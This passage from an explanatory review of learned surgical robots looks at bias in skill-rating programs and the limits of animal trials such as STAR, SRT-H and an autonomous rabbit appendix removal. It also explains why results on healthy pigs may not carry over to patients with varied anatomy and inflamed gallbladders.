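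The team compared TWIX with two other remedies on needle handling at USC. Extra training data reduced underskilling bias by 3.7% but increased overskilling bias by 6.7%. Training first on surgical videos reduced underskilling bias by 7.7% but increased overskilling bias by 7.0%. TWIX reduced underskilling bias by 3.0% and overskilling bias by 4.0%.

If a developer kept only the demonstrations that a program rated highly, underskilling would remove good examples from some groups. Suppose two hospitals each contribute 100 good demonstrations, and the program wrongly rejects 10 from one and 40 from the other. The second hospital's share of those kept falls from 50% to 40%, so its patients count for less in the average error that training minimises. Overskilling would let clumsy movements into the training set, mostly from the groups whose skill the program overrates.

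Selecting demonstrations by their ratings could exclude useful ones, even if the ratings were unbiased. A surgeon who drops the needle and regrasps it scores lower on needle handling, but Kim and colleagues deliberately recorded such recoveries so that their robot could learn from them.

### Do patients' traits change performance?

If surgical AI resembles melanoma classifiers, it will work less well for patients who are under-represented in its training data. The best direct evidence comes from comparing easy and difficult operations. Surgeons in Golany and colleagues' study graded the difficulty of each gallbladder removal from 1 to 5, based on inflammation, scar tissue, abnormal anatomy, complications and other factors. The phase recognition program was right 92% of the time at level 1, 88% at level 3 and 81% at levels 4 and 5. Agreement between two surgeons fell only slightly, from 92%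 on the simplest operations to 90% on the hardest.

Levels 4 and 5 supplied 23% of the training videos and level 1 only 20%, so rarity does not explain this decline well. Hard operations probably differ more from one another, so the same number of recordings covers them less completely. The estimate for the hardest levels comes from only 12 test videos. Agreement between surgeons stayed steady partly because the team had excluded 77 videos on which two annotators agreed less than 80% of the time.

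Inflammation alone had no clear effect. The program reached 89% on the seven test operations with cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, compared with 90% on those without complications. The evidence therefore supports the view that difficult operations as a whole affect the program's performance, but it is unclear which patient feature is responsible.

In one comparison by patient anatomy, SAIS's low ratings for needle handling were more often right when the patient had a larger prostate. In Gronau, they were right about 80% of the time when the prostate was no larger than 49 millilitres and 93% when it was larger. The figures were 73% and 88% in Houston, and 71% and 75% at USC. Chance is a less likely explanation because the difference was in the same direction at all three hospitals, but different surgeons may have operated on the two groups. The problem with this measure described earlier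 also applies here.

A disease trait such as tumour size can also affect a program's performance more in a new population. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* describes a program for detecting pancreatic cancer, which is a diagnostic rather than surgical task. When the program was moved from Taiwan to the United States, its overall score fell only from above 0.99 to 0.92 out of 1, but it found just 63.1% of tumours under 2 centimetres, down from 92.1%.

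No one appears to have published a comparable measurement of how patients' sex, age, body size or ethnicity affects programs that interpret surgical video. Bar and colleagues listed all four in 2020 as questions for later work. According to the SAGES CVS Challenge website, its videos cover a wide diversity of patient demographics, but the dataset summary in Alapatt and colleagues' paper includes no patient traits, and none of the subsets used to test robustness was based on one. Country is a poor substitute for these traits because it also reflects training, equipment and how early people reach surgery. Kiyasseh and colleagues found that SAIS underrated male medical students practising on a model, but that concerns the operator's sex, not the patient's. They had too few surgeons to test for effects of sex, race or ethnicity in real operations.

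There appears to be no such evidence for learned policies either. The closest is Chen and colleagues' test on abnormal pig gallbladders, but that test concerns anatomy and was too small to show a reliable difference.

An indirect effect is still plausible, because some groups may have more difficult operations. For example, fat can hide the duct in heavier patients. Suppose a program is 92% accurate on easy operations and 81% on hard ones, and that hard operations make up 10% of one group's operations and 40% of another's. Its accuracy would be 90.9% for the first group and 87.6% for the second, even if it treated patients with the same anatomy identically. Researchers would have to measure the share of hard operations in each group to know whether this happens.

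Skin colour could directly affect how well a robot closes skin wounds. A policy trained only on pale silicone pads would have no examples of a dark suture against dark skin.

### From a wrong label to a wrong movement

These studies measure whether a program's labels are right, but the program never controls an instrument. The next frame of a recorded operation is the same whatever the program predicts, so a video study cannot measure compounding error.

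In Bar and colleagues' videos, the program placed more than 90% of phase changes within 45 seconds of when they occurred. That is accurate enough to help a surgeon find a moment in a recording. But a robot that began the clipping phase 45 seconds early could close a clip before the duct was fully exposed, though a policy that also checked the tissue might wait.

Brief phases of an operation have little effect on a program's training or on its overall accuracy. Golany and colleagues' program correctly labelled 96% of the footage in which surgeons separated the gallbladder from the liver, but 82% of the footage of clipping and cutting.

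The programs built by Golany and colleagues and by Bar and colleagues could also use later parts of a recording to interpret earlier ones, which a robot can't do during an operation. Golany and colleagues' program scored 78% when given one frame at a time and 89% when given the whole video. A live version could use only current and past frames, so its accuracy might fall between the two. SAGES required its competitors to work within that limit, which is closer to what a robot has available.

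The effect of a wrong label also depends on how the robot uses it. If the label selects which policy to run, one error can start the wrong action. The phase predictor in one surgical robot failed when its developers moved to live rabbits. A policy that works directly from images may have no label to get wrong, but it could still put the instrument in the wrong place, and recorded video cannot show by how many millimetres.

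## Trials on animal tissue and in live animals

Trials in animals can measure how far off a robot's movements are. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues tested a robot that sewed the cut ends of a pig's bowel back together (*Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, 2022). When it misplaced a stitch, an operator had to shift the suturing tool by 3.9 millimetres on average, and by up to 8.2, before the robot tried again.

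An animal trial is evidence about training-data bias only if the robot learned its movements from data. In July 2026, for example, a team at the University of California San Diego reported that humanoid robots had removed the gallbladders of two live pigs. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) describes the robots as "guided by surgeons", and Humanoid.guide's *Unitree G1 humanoid performs live animal surgery in study* describes them as teleoperated. Surgeons, rather than a learned policy, controlled the robots' movements, so the operations provide no evidence about learned surgery.

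The robots in the other trials learned different amounts, from very different data:

| Trial | What the robot learned | Training data | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, bowel joining (2022) | when the tissue is still | 9,294 labelled examples from operations on pigs | 4 live pigs | all four completed, with 29 of 86 stitches corrected |
| SRT-H, part of gallbladder removal (2025) | all movements | about 18,000 demonstrations on pig gallbladders | 8 pig gallbladders, ex vivo | 8 of 8 completed |
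| Three assisting tasks (2025) | movements | simulation | a live animal | completed, according to the university |
| Appendix removal (2026) | all movements | 849 demonstrations on 4 live rabbits | 4 other live rabbits | 3 of 4 completed |
| Camera control in kidney removal (2026) | how to read the scene and where surgeons look | labelled video and surgeons' eye movements | 2 live pigs | no intervention for 91% and 77% of the time |

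### STAR: bowel joining from an engineered plan

An anastomosis is the surgical joining of two ends of bowel. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) holds a motorised suturing tool with one robotic arm and the cameras with another. Before the robot started, a surgeon cut a loop of the pig's bowel and hung the two ends from the abdominal wall with threads. The team put small fluorescent markers on the corners of the tissue.

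From there, STAR mostly followed rules that engineers had written. The cameras measured the bowel's surface in three dimensions, and software planned a row of stitches 3 millimetres apart between the markers. After each stitch, the software checked whether any marker had moved more than 3 millimetres and, if so, advised the operator to make a new plan. An assistant cleared the loose thread. In the pigs, the operator also fine-tuned the robot's starting position and approved the firing of the needle, which the team had not required on phantoms.

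Saeidi and colleagues describe two learned programs, only one of which helped run the robot in the pigs. It detected when the bowel had stopped moving between breaths, so that the robot could measure and stitch still tissue. Its training examples came from earlier bowel operations on pigs. It was right in 92% of tests on synthetic bowel and 90% of 60 samples from the live animals. The other program finds the corners of the bowel without markers, and the team proposed using it to replace the markers in future. They trained it on 25 frames of a 45-second video of a phantom and tested it on 25 other frames from the same video, each less than a second away from a training frame.

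Later reviews have misdescribed the trial. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* (2024) says neural networks determined where the stitching started and ended, but in the pigs the markers did that. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (2026) lists STAR as an example, but the version that operated on the pigs followed a planner and did not learn by reinforcement. News of the trial also prompted Vrasmasu's warning about robots that rely on flawed clinical data, but the team did not train STAR on recordings of patients.

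STAR placed 57 of its 86 stitches in the pigs (66%) correctly on the first attempt, compared with 83% on phantoms. Saeidi and colleagues attribute the extra failures to conditions in the live animals, including differences in body size, bowel too swollen to fit in the tool's jaws, and instruments that bent against the ports. An engineered robot can therefore also lose accuracy when it moves from phantoms to living tissue. When a learned policy shows a similar drop, its demonstrations may not be the only cause.

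After the pigs had recovered for a week, the team removed the joined bowel and tested it at pressures up to 1.2 pounds per square inch. Two of STAR's four joins held at the maximum pressure, and the other two failed at 0.23 and 0.12. A surgeon had sewn the bowel of a fifth pig by hand for comparison, and that join also held. The surgeon took 26 minutes, and STAR took an average of 62. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons at making leak-free joins, which is hard to reconcile with the two that failed at low pressure.

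Robotics 24/7's *Johns Hopkins STAR Performs First Robotic Laparascopic Surgery Without Human Guidance* makes a stronger claim, quoting Axel Krieger, the senior author, as saying that in four animals STAR "produced significantly better results than humans". The trial had only one comparison pig, so it cannot support that claim. STAR was compared with several surgeons on phantoms, where its stitches were more evenly spaced than theirs. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* (2026) also reports the phantom result as if it came from the pigs.

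### SRT-H: learned clipping and cutting

In SRT-H, a later system from Krieger's group, learned policies produce the movements themselves. Kim and colleagues use a high-level policy to give instructions in words and a low-level policy to turn each instruction into instrument movements. The high-level policy outputs a task, such as placing the first clip on the left tube, and a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". It also outputs a flag that determines which of the two instructions the low-level policy receives. In training, the flag was off for ordinary demonstrations and on for those in which the operator recovered from a staged mistake.

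The team also fine-tuned the high-level policy with a form of DAgger, which adds a policy's own mistakes to its training data. The dataset therefore did not depend entirely on an operator guessing which mistakes the robot would make.

The trial covered the 17 steps of clipping and cutting the duct and artery. Hansen and colleagues list these as one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight returns to a starting position to load a clip or change the instrument. The steps begin only after someone has cleared the tissue around the duct and artery. When the team recorded the demonstrations, a third robotic arm held the gallbladder nearly upright, and boxes in the operator's headset marked where the instruments should start. If the trial used the same arrangement, the policy always started from a position like those in the demonstrations, which is an assumption behind the theoretical limits on compounding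 error.

Kim and colleagues report that SRT-H completed every step on all eight test gallbladders without human intervention. According to ZME Science, it corrected itself an average of six times per procedure. The team's videos show some of the errors it corrected. In one, the clip applier closes in on both tubes at once, and in others it overshoots its target or the grasper misses the gallbladder. A policy that could not recover from such errors might have failed on many of the eight specimens. Kim and colleagues compared SRT-H with simpler versions, including one without corrective instructions and one without the two-level structure, and concluded that the two-level structure improved recovery.

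The trial is therefore good evidence that a robot can correct its own small errors on tissue like that in its training data, but weaker evidence that it can do so on unfamiliar tissue. Hansen and colleagues discarded abnormal specimens from the training set, and if they screened the eight test specimens the same way, the robot was not tested on abnormal anatomy. Even for ordinary anatomy, eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%.

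In a separate demonstration, the team added red dye to imitate blood, which was absent from the training data, and reports that the policy still performed well. This tests how the policy handles a change in colour, but not how it handles a vessel that keeps bleeding and hides the duct.

Krieger told Science Friday that the team had compared SRT-H with only one surgeon. The robot moved more smoothly than the surgeon but was slower, and the team ran it slowly so that someone could intervene. Krieger took the smoothness as an early sign that the robot was approaching an expert's level. But a robot can move smoothly and still place a clip in the wrong spot, and one surgeon is a poor standard for experts in general.

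### Policies trained in simulation

In July 2025, *Science Robotics* published both Kim and colleagues' results and a live-animal trial of policies trained in simulation. Yonghao Long and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) used reinforcement learning, so the movements did not have to come from recordings of surgeons. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) lists the three tasks as holding tissue back, picking up gauze and placing clips.

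The robot relied on visual input alone, according to CUHK (2025). CUHK's *Embodied Intelligence Platform for Surgical Robot Automation* outlines the robot's control system, which combines the learned policy with separate programs that interpret the image. It also has a conventional visual servoing controller, which repeatedly compares the camera image with the target and moves the instrument to reduce the difference. If a design like this gives the policy the positions of the instrument and the target instead of a raw image, the simulated tissue doesn't have to look real, but it still has to move realistically when the robot pulls on it.

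Training in simulation removes the habits of particular surgeons from the movement data, and it can include positions that nobody has recorded in a hospital. But it also introduces the simulator's approximations, and any program that interprets images still depends on the images it learned from. The choice of tasks also reduced the risk, because a robot can pick up gauze it has dropped, and none of the three tasks involved cutting or electric current.

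The trial took place on a live animal, as CUHK announced in August 2025. MedTech Spectrum called it a "clinical validation of autonomous surgery", which wrongly suggests that it involved patients.

### Recording surgeons who use ordinary instruments

In a preprint from September 2026, Yee and colleagues instead trained a policy on demonstrations from live animals. Several of the researchers are affiliated with Rosota, a company in Seoul. Their robot removes a rabbit's appendix with two general-purpose arms, one holding a grasper and the other an instrument that cuts with electric current.

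The surgeon performed the demonstrations without a robot, using ordinary keyhole instruments, each with a small sensor unit on the part of the shaft that stays outside the body. The port in the abdominal wall limits a rigid instrument to tilting in two directions, turning and sliding in or out, so a few sensors are enough to reconstruct its position. Another sensor on the handle measures how far the jaws are open. The unit measured the instrument's depth with a typical error of 1.4 millimetres. When the team located the shaft from video instead, the median error was 10.7 millimetres, similar to the largest average error in Chen and colleagues' estimates.

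This method could widen the range of surgeons and patients in training data. Yee and colleagues cite a sample of American hospital admissions from 2012 to 2019, in which surgeons performed about three quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations without a robot. Those operations produce video but no motion data. With this method, a hospital that cannot afford a surgical robot could still record demonstrations.

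Sensor delays also caused a systematic error in the labels. In the first version of the unit, the depth reading reached the log about 350 milliseconds late and the angle readings about 25 milliseconds late, so each recorded position combined recent angles with an older depth. After the team corrected each sensor's delay, the policy lifted the appendix in 13 of 16 simulated attempts, compared with 3 of 16 without the correction.

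The usual check, prediction error on held-out demonstrations, would not have revealed this fault. The policy trained on uncorrected data had the lower error, 0.138 compared with 0.148. The held-out recordings contained the same delay, so a policy could match them closely and still fail to coordinate depth and angle.

### Lower prediction error, more safety violations

Before operating on live animals, Yee and colleagues compared 31 policy designs in a simulator. They trained the designs on 533 demonstrations that two surgeons had recorded on two rabbit cadavers, and built the simulated organs from depth measurements of the same kind of scene. Each design made 16 attempts. The team counted a safety violation when the instrument's shaft strayed more than 10 millimetres from the port, which happened when the policy pushed hard on tissue or drove the instrument into the floor. An attempt counted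 as a full approach if the policy lifted the appendix, reached the place to cut and closed the jaws on tissue without a violation.

The policies interpreted images with DINOv3, a large network pretrained on general images. The team left most of it fixed and retrained between none and four of its final blocks on the surgical demonstrations. The more blocks they retrained, the better the policy predicted the surgeons' movements and the more often it broke the safety limit:

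| Blocks retrained | Prediction error | Attempts with a violation | Full approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 1 of 16 (6%) | 7 of 16 |
| 1 | 0.148 | 3 of 16 (19%) | 13 of 16 |
| 2 | 0.146 | 3 of 16 (19%) | 8 of 16 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 6 of 16 |
| 4 | 0.142 | 11 of 16 (69%) | 5 of 16 |

Compounding error could explain this result, since prediction error does not measure it. A network with more retrained blocks may also have learned to depend on details of the training video, which would make it perform worse in the simulator, where images look different from those of a real camera. This could account for part of the rise in violations. Whatever the cause, a developer who chose among the five policies by lowest prediction error would have picked the one with the most violations.

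A low violation count isn't enough either, since a policy that does nothing never breaks the limit. GR00T-H, which had done best in the Open-H team's suturing tests, had only 2 violations in 16 attempts but made no full approaches. Yee and colleagues tried 24 saved versions of it, and none closed the jaws on tissue. The comparison was not quite fair, because most of the other designs received information about the stage of the operation and GR00T-H did not. Still, even after further training on the rabbit demonstrations, its broad surgical training did not carry over to this robot and task.

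The team chose the design with one retrained block. It predicted 16 movements at a time and carried out 3 before predicting again. When it carried out only one, violations rose from 19% to 69%. This fits the theory that carrying out several movements per prediction limits compounding error.

The chosen policy had no violations in about 18 minutes of controlling the real arms on a rabbit cadaver, and the shaft stayed within 0.23 millimetres of the port. The simulator had therefore overestimated this policy's risk. Its percentages are better for comparing designs than for predicting how often a real robot would fail.

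### A phase predictor that failed on live tissue

The rabbit policy receives images from only the last 0.2 seconds, which is too short a period to show how far the operation has progressed. It therefore needs a second input that gives the current phase: approaching with the grasper, lifting, approaching with the cutting instrument, or cutting. Yee and colleagues trained a separate program to predict the phase from recent video.

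In the simulator, the policy made a full approach in 81% of attempts when given the correct phase but only 25% when it relied on the predictor. A predictor trained on simulated images raised this to 38%. On the real arms with a cadaver, the predictor typically jumped to the cutting phase within about 11 seconds. Because the phases always occur in the same order, the team had designed the predictor's phase output to move only forwards, so it could not return to an earlier phase.

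In the live rabbits, the surgeon chose the phase by pressing a key, and the predictor matched the surgeon's choice on 24.6% of control steps, compared with about 25% expected from picking one of the four phases at random. Yee and colleagues attribute this failure to the endoscope used in the trial and compare it to the loss of accuracy that Renz-Kiefel and colleagues found between hospitals.

The surgeon therefore did more than supervise the trial. The policy had to be told when the cutting phase had begun, which left one of the most important decisions in the operation to a person. The three completed operations are evidence that the policy could make the right movements in each phase, but not that the robot could have worked out when to cut.

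### Why the policy did not receive the jaw position

Yee and colleagues also left the current opening of the instrument's jaws out of the policy's input, although this measurement is reliable. They explain that a policy given this measurement learns to keep closing the jaws when they are already closed. This is the copycat problem described earlier, since jaws that are closed at one moment in a demonstration are nearly always closed a tenth of a second later. A policy that relied on the measurement could fail to start closing the jaws, or fail to reopen them after a bad grasp. Without it, the policy has to use the image to decide how far to open or close the jaws.

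The robot still used the jaw position in a safety check outside the policy. Current could flow only if the cutting jaws were closed, the policy's request exceeded a threshold twice in a row, the electrosurgery system was armed, and an operator held a separate safety control in the permitted state. A measurement that would mislead a learned policy can therefore still be useful in a rule written by engineers.

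### Training and testing on live rabbits

For the final policy, Yee and colleagues recorded 1,003 attempts on four live rabbits in a single session. They dropped 154, mostly because the sensor data was poor or the recording was not part of the procedure. The remaining 849 demonstrations last 135 minutes in total, an average of less than 10 seconds each.

For those demonstrations, the surgeon rehearsed the cut several times in each of the four rabbits with the current off, then made it once with the current on. The dataset therefore has at most four examples of living tissue separating under current. As with the pig gallbladders in ImitateCholec, a policy can learn far less about the irreversible part of the task than the number of demonstrations suggests.

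The team also tested whether demonstrations from dead tissue would help. They trained one policy from scratch on the live recordings and another that started from the policy trained on cadavers, using a quarter, half or all of the live data:

| Share of live data | Error, trained from scratch | Error, pretrained on cadavers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.413 | 1.221 |
| 50% | 1.173 | 1.176 |
| 100% | 1.173 | 1.157 |

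Pretraining reduced the error by about 14% with a quarter of the live data and made almost no difference with more. All six policies passed the team's acceptance tests, which checked, for example, how often the policy requested current at the wrong time. Yee and colleagues conclude that a policy for live tissue must be trained on live tissue. The experiment does not establish this, because they did not test a cadaver-trained policy in a live rabbit. It also relies on prediction error, which they had found in simulations to be a poor guide to safety.

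The acceptance tests used the last 5% of the live recordings, or about 42 demonstrations. If the team recorded the rabbits one after another, all of these probably came from the last animal, whose earlier demonstrations were in the training set. In that case, the system was not tested on an unfamiliar rabbit until the trial.

The trial took place on one day with four new rabbits. For each rabbit, the surgeon placed the instruments, compared their positions with the range in the demonstrations, and handed control to the robot. In three rabbits, the policy completed the task, from the first approach to the cut, without the surgeon touching the instruments. It took 34, 17 and 15 seconds. The current was on for 10.8 seconds in total, always with the cutting jaws closed, and the shaft stayed within 0.84 millimetres of the port. Yee and colleagues believe that no learned policy had used electrosurgery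 in a living animal before.

In the operation on the fourth rabbit, the robot's left arm was in an awkward joint position at hand-over, and the joint-limit controller stopped it before the policy had moved anything. The surgeon completed the operation by hand. The robot therefore succeeded in three of four operations, and the policy succeeded in all three that it started. These are too few operations to estimate a success rate reliably. All four rabbits survived the week of observation with no visible abnormality.

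The check at hand-over provides a little evidence about unfamiliar conditions. In one of the successful operations, all six measurements of the instruments' positions were within the range in the demonstrations, but in the other two, only four of the six were. The policy could therefore succeed from some unfamiliar starting positions, but the trial did not test unusual anatomy.

### Camera control during a whole operation

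The rabbit policy was in control for about a minute in total. Researchers in China tested a robot for much longer in a less dangerous job, holding the camera while a surgeon removed a pig's kidney. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a program that recognises the stage of the operation and the surgeon's actions, estimates where the surgeon is looking, and decides whether to move the camera. The team tracked senior surgeons' eyes while they operated on a simulator and watched videos of real operations, to learn how attention shifts during surgery.

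An expert with 27 years of experience then removed a pig's kidney in 16 minutes, with the robot controlling the camera 90.8% of the time. People handled the camera only to clean its lens briefly. A surgeon with 5 years of experience took 35 minutes on another pig and moved the camera by hand four times, with the robot controlling it 76.6% of the time. The team found no tissue injury from the camera's movements in either operation.

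The team suggests that the expert's standard way of working matched what the robot had learned. That is the pattern to expect if a robot trained on senior surgeons suits other surgeons less well. But the second pig's bowel also became distended during the operation, which disrupted the image recognition and triggered an unwanted camera movement. Each surgeon operated only once, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the surgeon from that of the animal. Each surgeon would have to operate on several pigs to do that.

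## Why success in animals may not carry over to patients

Testing more pigs would make those results more precise, but the results would still apply only to healthy pigs. This limit matters for gallbladder removal, because surgeons have measured how human gallbladders vary, while Kim and colleagues trained and tested their robot only on pig gallbladders.

### The pig's gallbladder and the patient's

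Zadey, Leraas and colleagues (2023), in *KeyLoop retractor for global gasless laparoscopy*, had five experienced surgeons each operate on three pigs to test a tool that lifts the abdominal wall. A pig's gallbladder lies deep in the liver and sticks firmly to it, so a surgeon can easily puncture it while peeling it away. Four of the five surgeons did so in all three of their pigs. But a pig's duct and artery are longer than a person's and have no fat or inflammation around them, so they are much easier to dissect. Operating times fell from one pig to the next as the surgeons adapted to the anatomy.

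These surgeons had learned on people and had trouble with pigs. A policy trained on pigs would face the opposite change, from pigs to people, and it would not adapt from one patient to the next unless someone retrained it.

*Description of the Dunning-Kruger effect in general surgery residents during laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a study of trainee surgeons, reports instead that the pig's duct and artery lie so close together that they are harder to separate than in people, and its trainees clipped both together. The two accounts may be compatible, since long tubes without fat around them can still lie side by side. The trainees' pigs were also smaller, at 10 to 15 kilograms compared with about 30. Under either account, a robot trained on healthy pigs gets no practice at finding the two tubes in fat and scar tissue and telling them apart.

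The thickness of the gallbladder wall also varies with a patient's health. *Ultrasound of the Gallbladder*, a review of measurements, reports that a normal human wall is less than 3 millimetres thick and that diabetes and obesity thicken it. In a British study described below, scans showed a thick wall in 33% of 8,548 patients. A thick wall folds differently when an instrument grasps it, and training data from healthy animals is unlikely to include many thick walls.

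The closest comparisons of stiffness between pig and human tissue come from organs other than the gallbladder. *Comparison of the Biomechanical Properties* found that the wall of the fundus, the upper part of the stomach, was about seven times as stiff in people as in pigs. In the main body of the stomach, pig tissue was nearly four times as stiff as human tissue, so no single correction factor could convert measurements from one species to the other. *Tensile properties of the rectal and sigmoid colon* found that human bowel was stiffer and stronger than pig bowel but stretched less before it failed. If a policy outputs movements instead of forces, the same 10-millimetre pull puts more force on stiffer tissue and could tear tissue that stretches less. Gallbladders would need to be measured separately to find out whether they differ in the same way.

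### How often human anatomy varies

Triantafyllou, Gondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Intraoperative Variations of Cystic Artery and Duct in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, pooled 27 studies of what surgeons saw while removing gallbladders from 9,618 patients. The artery was typical in 86% of patients and the duct in 89%. The main variations were:

| Variation | Share of patients | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
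| Artery behind the duct | 15.0% | 5.6–31.1% |
| Artery in front of the duct | 10.8% | 2.3–27.4% |
| Two arteries to the gallbladder | 7.2% | 5.0–9.7% |
| A loop of the liver's right artery near the duct | 6.3% | 1.7–13.4% |
| Artery below the duct | 6.2% | 3.6–9.4% |
| Duct shorter than 20 millimetres | 5.4% | 0.5–14.7% |
| A duct from the right side of the liver near the cystic duct | 1.0% | 0.1–2.7% |

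The intervals are wide because the studies' results differed, and only five studies reported on the duct. One patient can have several variations, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. *Anatomical variations of cystic artery, cystic duct, and gall bladder* reports that 31.9% of patients in a single series of 298 had at least one variation in the artery, duct or gallbladder.

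Surgeons may also miss some variations. Dandekar and Dandekar (2016), in *Cystic Artery*, dissected 82 cadavers and found two cystic arteries in 28% of them, about four times the rate in the pooled operations. The populations differed, but a dissector also has time to look for a second vessel that a surgeon might never uncover but a robot could still cut.

In keyhole gallbladder removal, misidentifying anatomy is a bigger danger than clumsy movement. According to Triantafyllou and colleagues, surgeons injure a bile duct in 0.3% to 0.7% of these operations, and misidentification causes more than 90% of those injuries. A trial on specimens with ordinary anatomy mostly tests how well the robot moves. Hansen and colleagues discarded about 10% of their pig specimens for abnormal anatomy, but a hospital cannot turn away the third of its patients whose anatomy is abnormal.

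Recordings from patients help less than their length suggests, because they include few cases of unusual anatomy. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) counts 99 gallbladder removals in the Versius recordings that make up most of Open-H's clinical data on this operation. If those patients were typical, about seven had two arteries supplying the gallbladder and about one had a stray duct from the liver. The chance that none of the 99 had the stray duct is about 36%.

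### Inflamed and scarred gallbladders

Disease changes the operation more often than unusual anatomy does. *Utilisation of an operative difficulty grading scale for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Griffiths, Hodson and colleagues, 2018) used records from 166 British hospitals, where surgeons had graded the difficulty of 8,680 operations from 1 to 4. The grade reflects the worst finding in the gallbladder, the duct and artery, or the surrounding adhesions (bands of scar tissue).

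| Grade | Typical findings | Share of operations | Bleeding | Changed to open surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | floppy gallbladder, thin and clear duct | 40.6% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| 2 | many stones, or fat around the duct | 30.0% | 8.4% | 0.5% |
| 3 | acute inflammation, abnormal anatomy or dense adhesions | 20.4% | 12.6% | 3.7% |
| 4 | hidden or gangrenous gallbladder, or a duct the surgeon cannot make out | 9.0% | 23.7% | 27.2% |

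Grade 4 operations also accounted for 13 of the 22 bile duct injuries with a recorded grade. A healthy pig's duct and artery would fit grade 1. Its gallbladder sits deep in the liver, which would count towards grade 3, but Kim and colleagues' robot did not have to peel it off the liver. Their trial therefore covered the part of the operation that is easiest in a pig.

The share of difficult operations depends on the hospital and the definition. Grades 3 and 4 made up 29% of the British operations. *Predictive factors of surgical difficulty in laparoscopic cholecystectomy in a secondary hospital* used a five-grade version of the same scale and rated 41.4% of 697 operations as grade 3 or above. *Validation of the Nassar Preoperative Risk Scale to Predict Intraoperative Difficulty* puts the usual figure at around 15%.

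Urgency also makes a large difference to how often adhesions hide the gallbladder. *Intra-operative gallbladder scoring predicts conversion of laparoscopic to open cholecystectomy* followed 504 patients in 16 countries. Adhesions completely buried the gallbladder in 22 of 281 planned operations (8%) and 65 of 223 emergency ones (29%). The paper prints the second figure as 23.1% because it divides the 65 emergency cases by the 281 planned operations.

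In Griffiths and colleagues' data, surgeons converted to open surgery in 6.3% of men and 2.4% of women, and in 5.8% of patients aged 65 or over compared with 0.9% of those under 40. Body weight made almost no difference to the conversion rate, although operations on heavier patients took slightly longer. A policy that performed badly on difficult gallbladders would therefore probably fail more often in men and older people, even if sex and age had no direct effect on its images. Conversion is only a rough guide to such failures, because it also depends on the surgeon's judgement.

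Sometimes the right decision is to stop. In *The value of percutaneous ultrasound in predicting conversion*, surgeons changed to open surgery in 24% of 542 patients with acute inflammation, compared with 3.8% of patients with uncomplicated stones. They did so most often because they could not confidently identify the cystic duct (47 of 130 cases). A trial cannot show whether a robot would recognise such a case if it uses only specimens with clear anatomy and counts only completed steps.

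### What tissue outside the body leaves out

ZME Science's *AI powered surgical robot performed a full operation* points out that because Kim and colleagues used organs from dead pigs, their robot did not have to deal with bleeding, breathing, unexpected anatomy or fog on the camera lens. The team acknowledged in its paper that moving to living tissue would bring several challenges.

Surgeons recorded bleeding in 8.5% of the British operations. Blood can hide the duct within seconds, and a policy has to respond while its view is getting worse. Kim and colleagues used red dye in their demonstration, but this did not test whether the policy could respond under those conditions.

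Researchers can reproduce some bleeding by running fluid through an organ's vessels. *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (2026) describes a supervised robot that used suction and heat to control bleeding in a spleen prepared this way outside the body. *Development and use of a Porcine Liver Model (PLM)* describes a pig-liver course for robotic surgeons in which red fluid ran through a large vein so that trainees could see when they had damaged a vessel. Researchers can use these models to test whether a robot finds and stops a bleed, but not how a patient is affected by losing blood while the robot looks for it.

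Breathing moves both the tissue and the ports through which the instruments enter. During the two live-pig operations in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), breathing and a slight drift of the robots' bases shifted the instruments' pivot points. Breathing can also cause errors in software that interprets images. *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* notes that one method of tracking blood assumes only fluids and instruments cause movement in the scene.

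Cutting with electric current produces smoke, which is a problem for a robot. The steps in Kim and colleagues' trial used clips and scissors, which produce no smoke, so the trial could not test how the robot would handle it. Surgeons usually use current to free the gallbladder from the liver, so a robot that performed the whole operation would have to work through the smoke or wait for it to clear.

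A robot for patients might also need different cameras. ZME Science reports that the wrist cameras on Kim and colleagues' robot were too bulky for the ports used in keyhole surgery. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) used a version of the policy without wrist cameras, but only for placing the first and third clips and cutting the duct. The eight successes were achieved with wrist cameras, so they do not establish how well a version that fits through the ports would perform.

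Some harm appears only after the operation. *Incidence, Risk Factors, and Time Trends for Bile Leakage After Cholecystectomy* examined 152,413 gallbladder removals in Sweden. Doctors detected a bile leak afterwards in 1.1% of patients, more often when the surgery was an emergency or the gallbladder was inflamed. A test on an organ on a bench has no recovery period, so a clip that would have slipped two days later counts as a success.

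### How trial design can raise the success rate

People usually prepare the scene before an experimental robot starts. In the trials described earlier, they cleared the tissue around the duct and artery, suspended the bowel or placed the instruments. This is sensible in early trials because it protects the animal and isolates the step under study. But it also removes much of the variation a robot would meet in patients, and the success rate does not include cases in which preparation would have been impossible.

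A starting position that always resembles those in the demonstrations can have a similar effect. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that Kim and colleagues' robot coped when they changed its starting position. This is evidence in the policy's favour, but its strength depends on how far and how often they moved the robot.

Trials also leave out some steps of an operation and some interruptions. In the humanoid operations, no clip applier fitted the robots, so surgeons clipped the duct and artery by hand. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* tested a teleoperated system on one pig and excluded an interruption when it measured how smoothly control resumed after a pause. That exclusion makes sense for measuring normal operation, but in a trial of autonomy, an interruption may be the best evidence of what the robot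 cannot handle.

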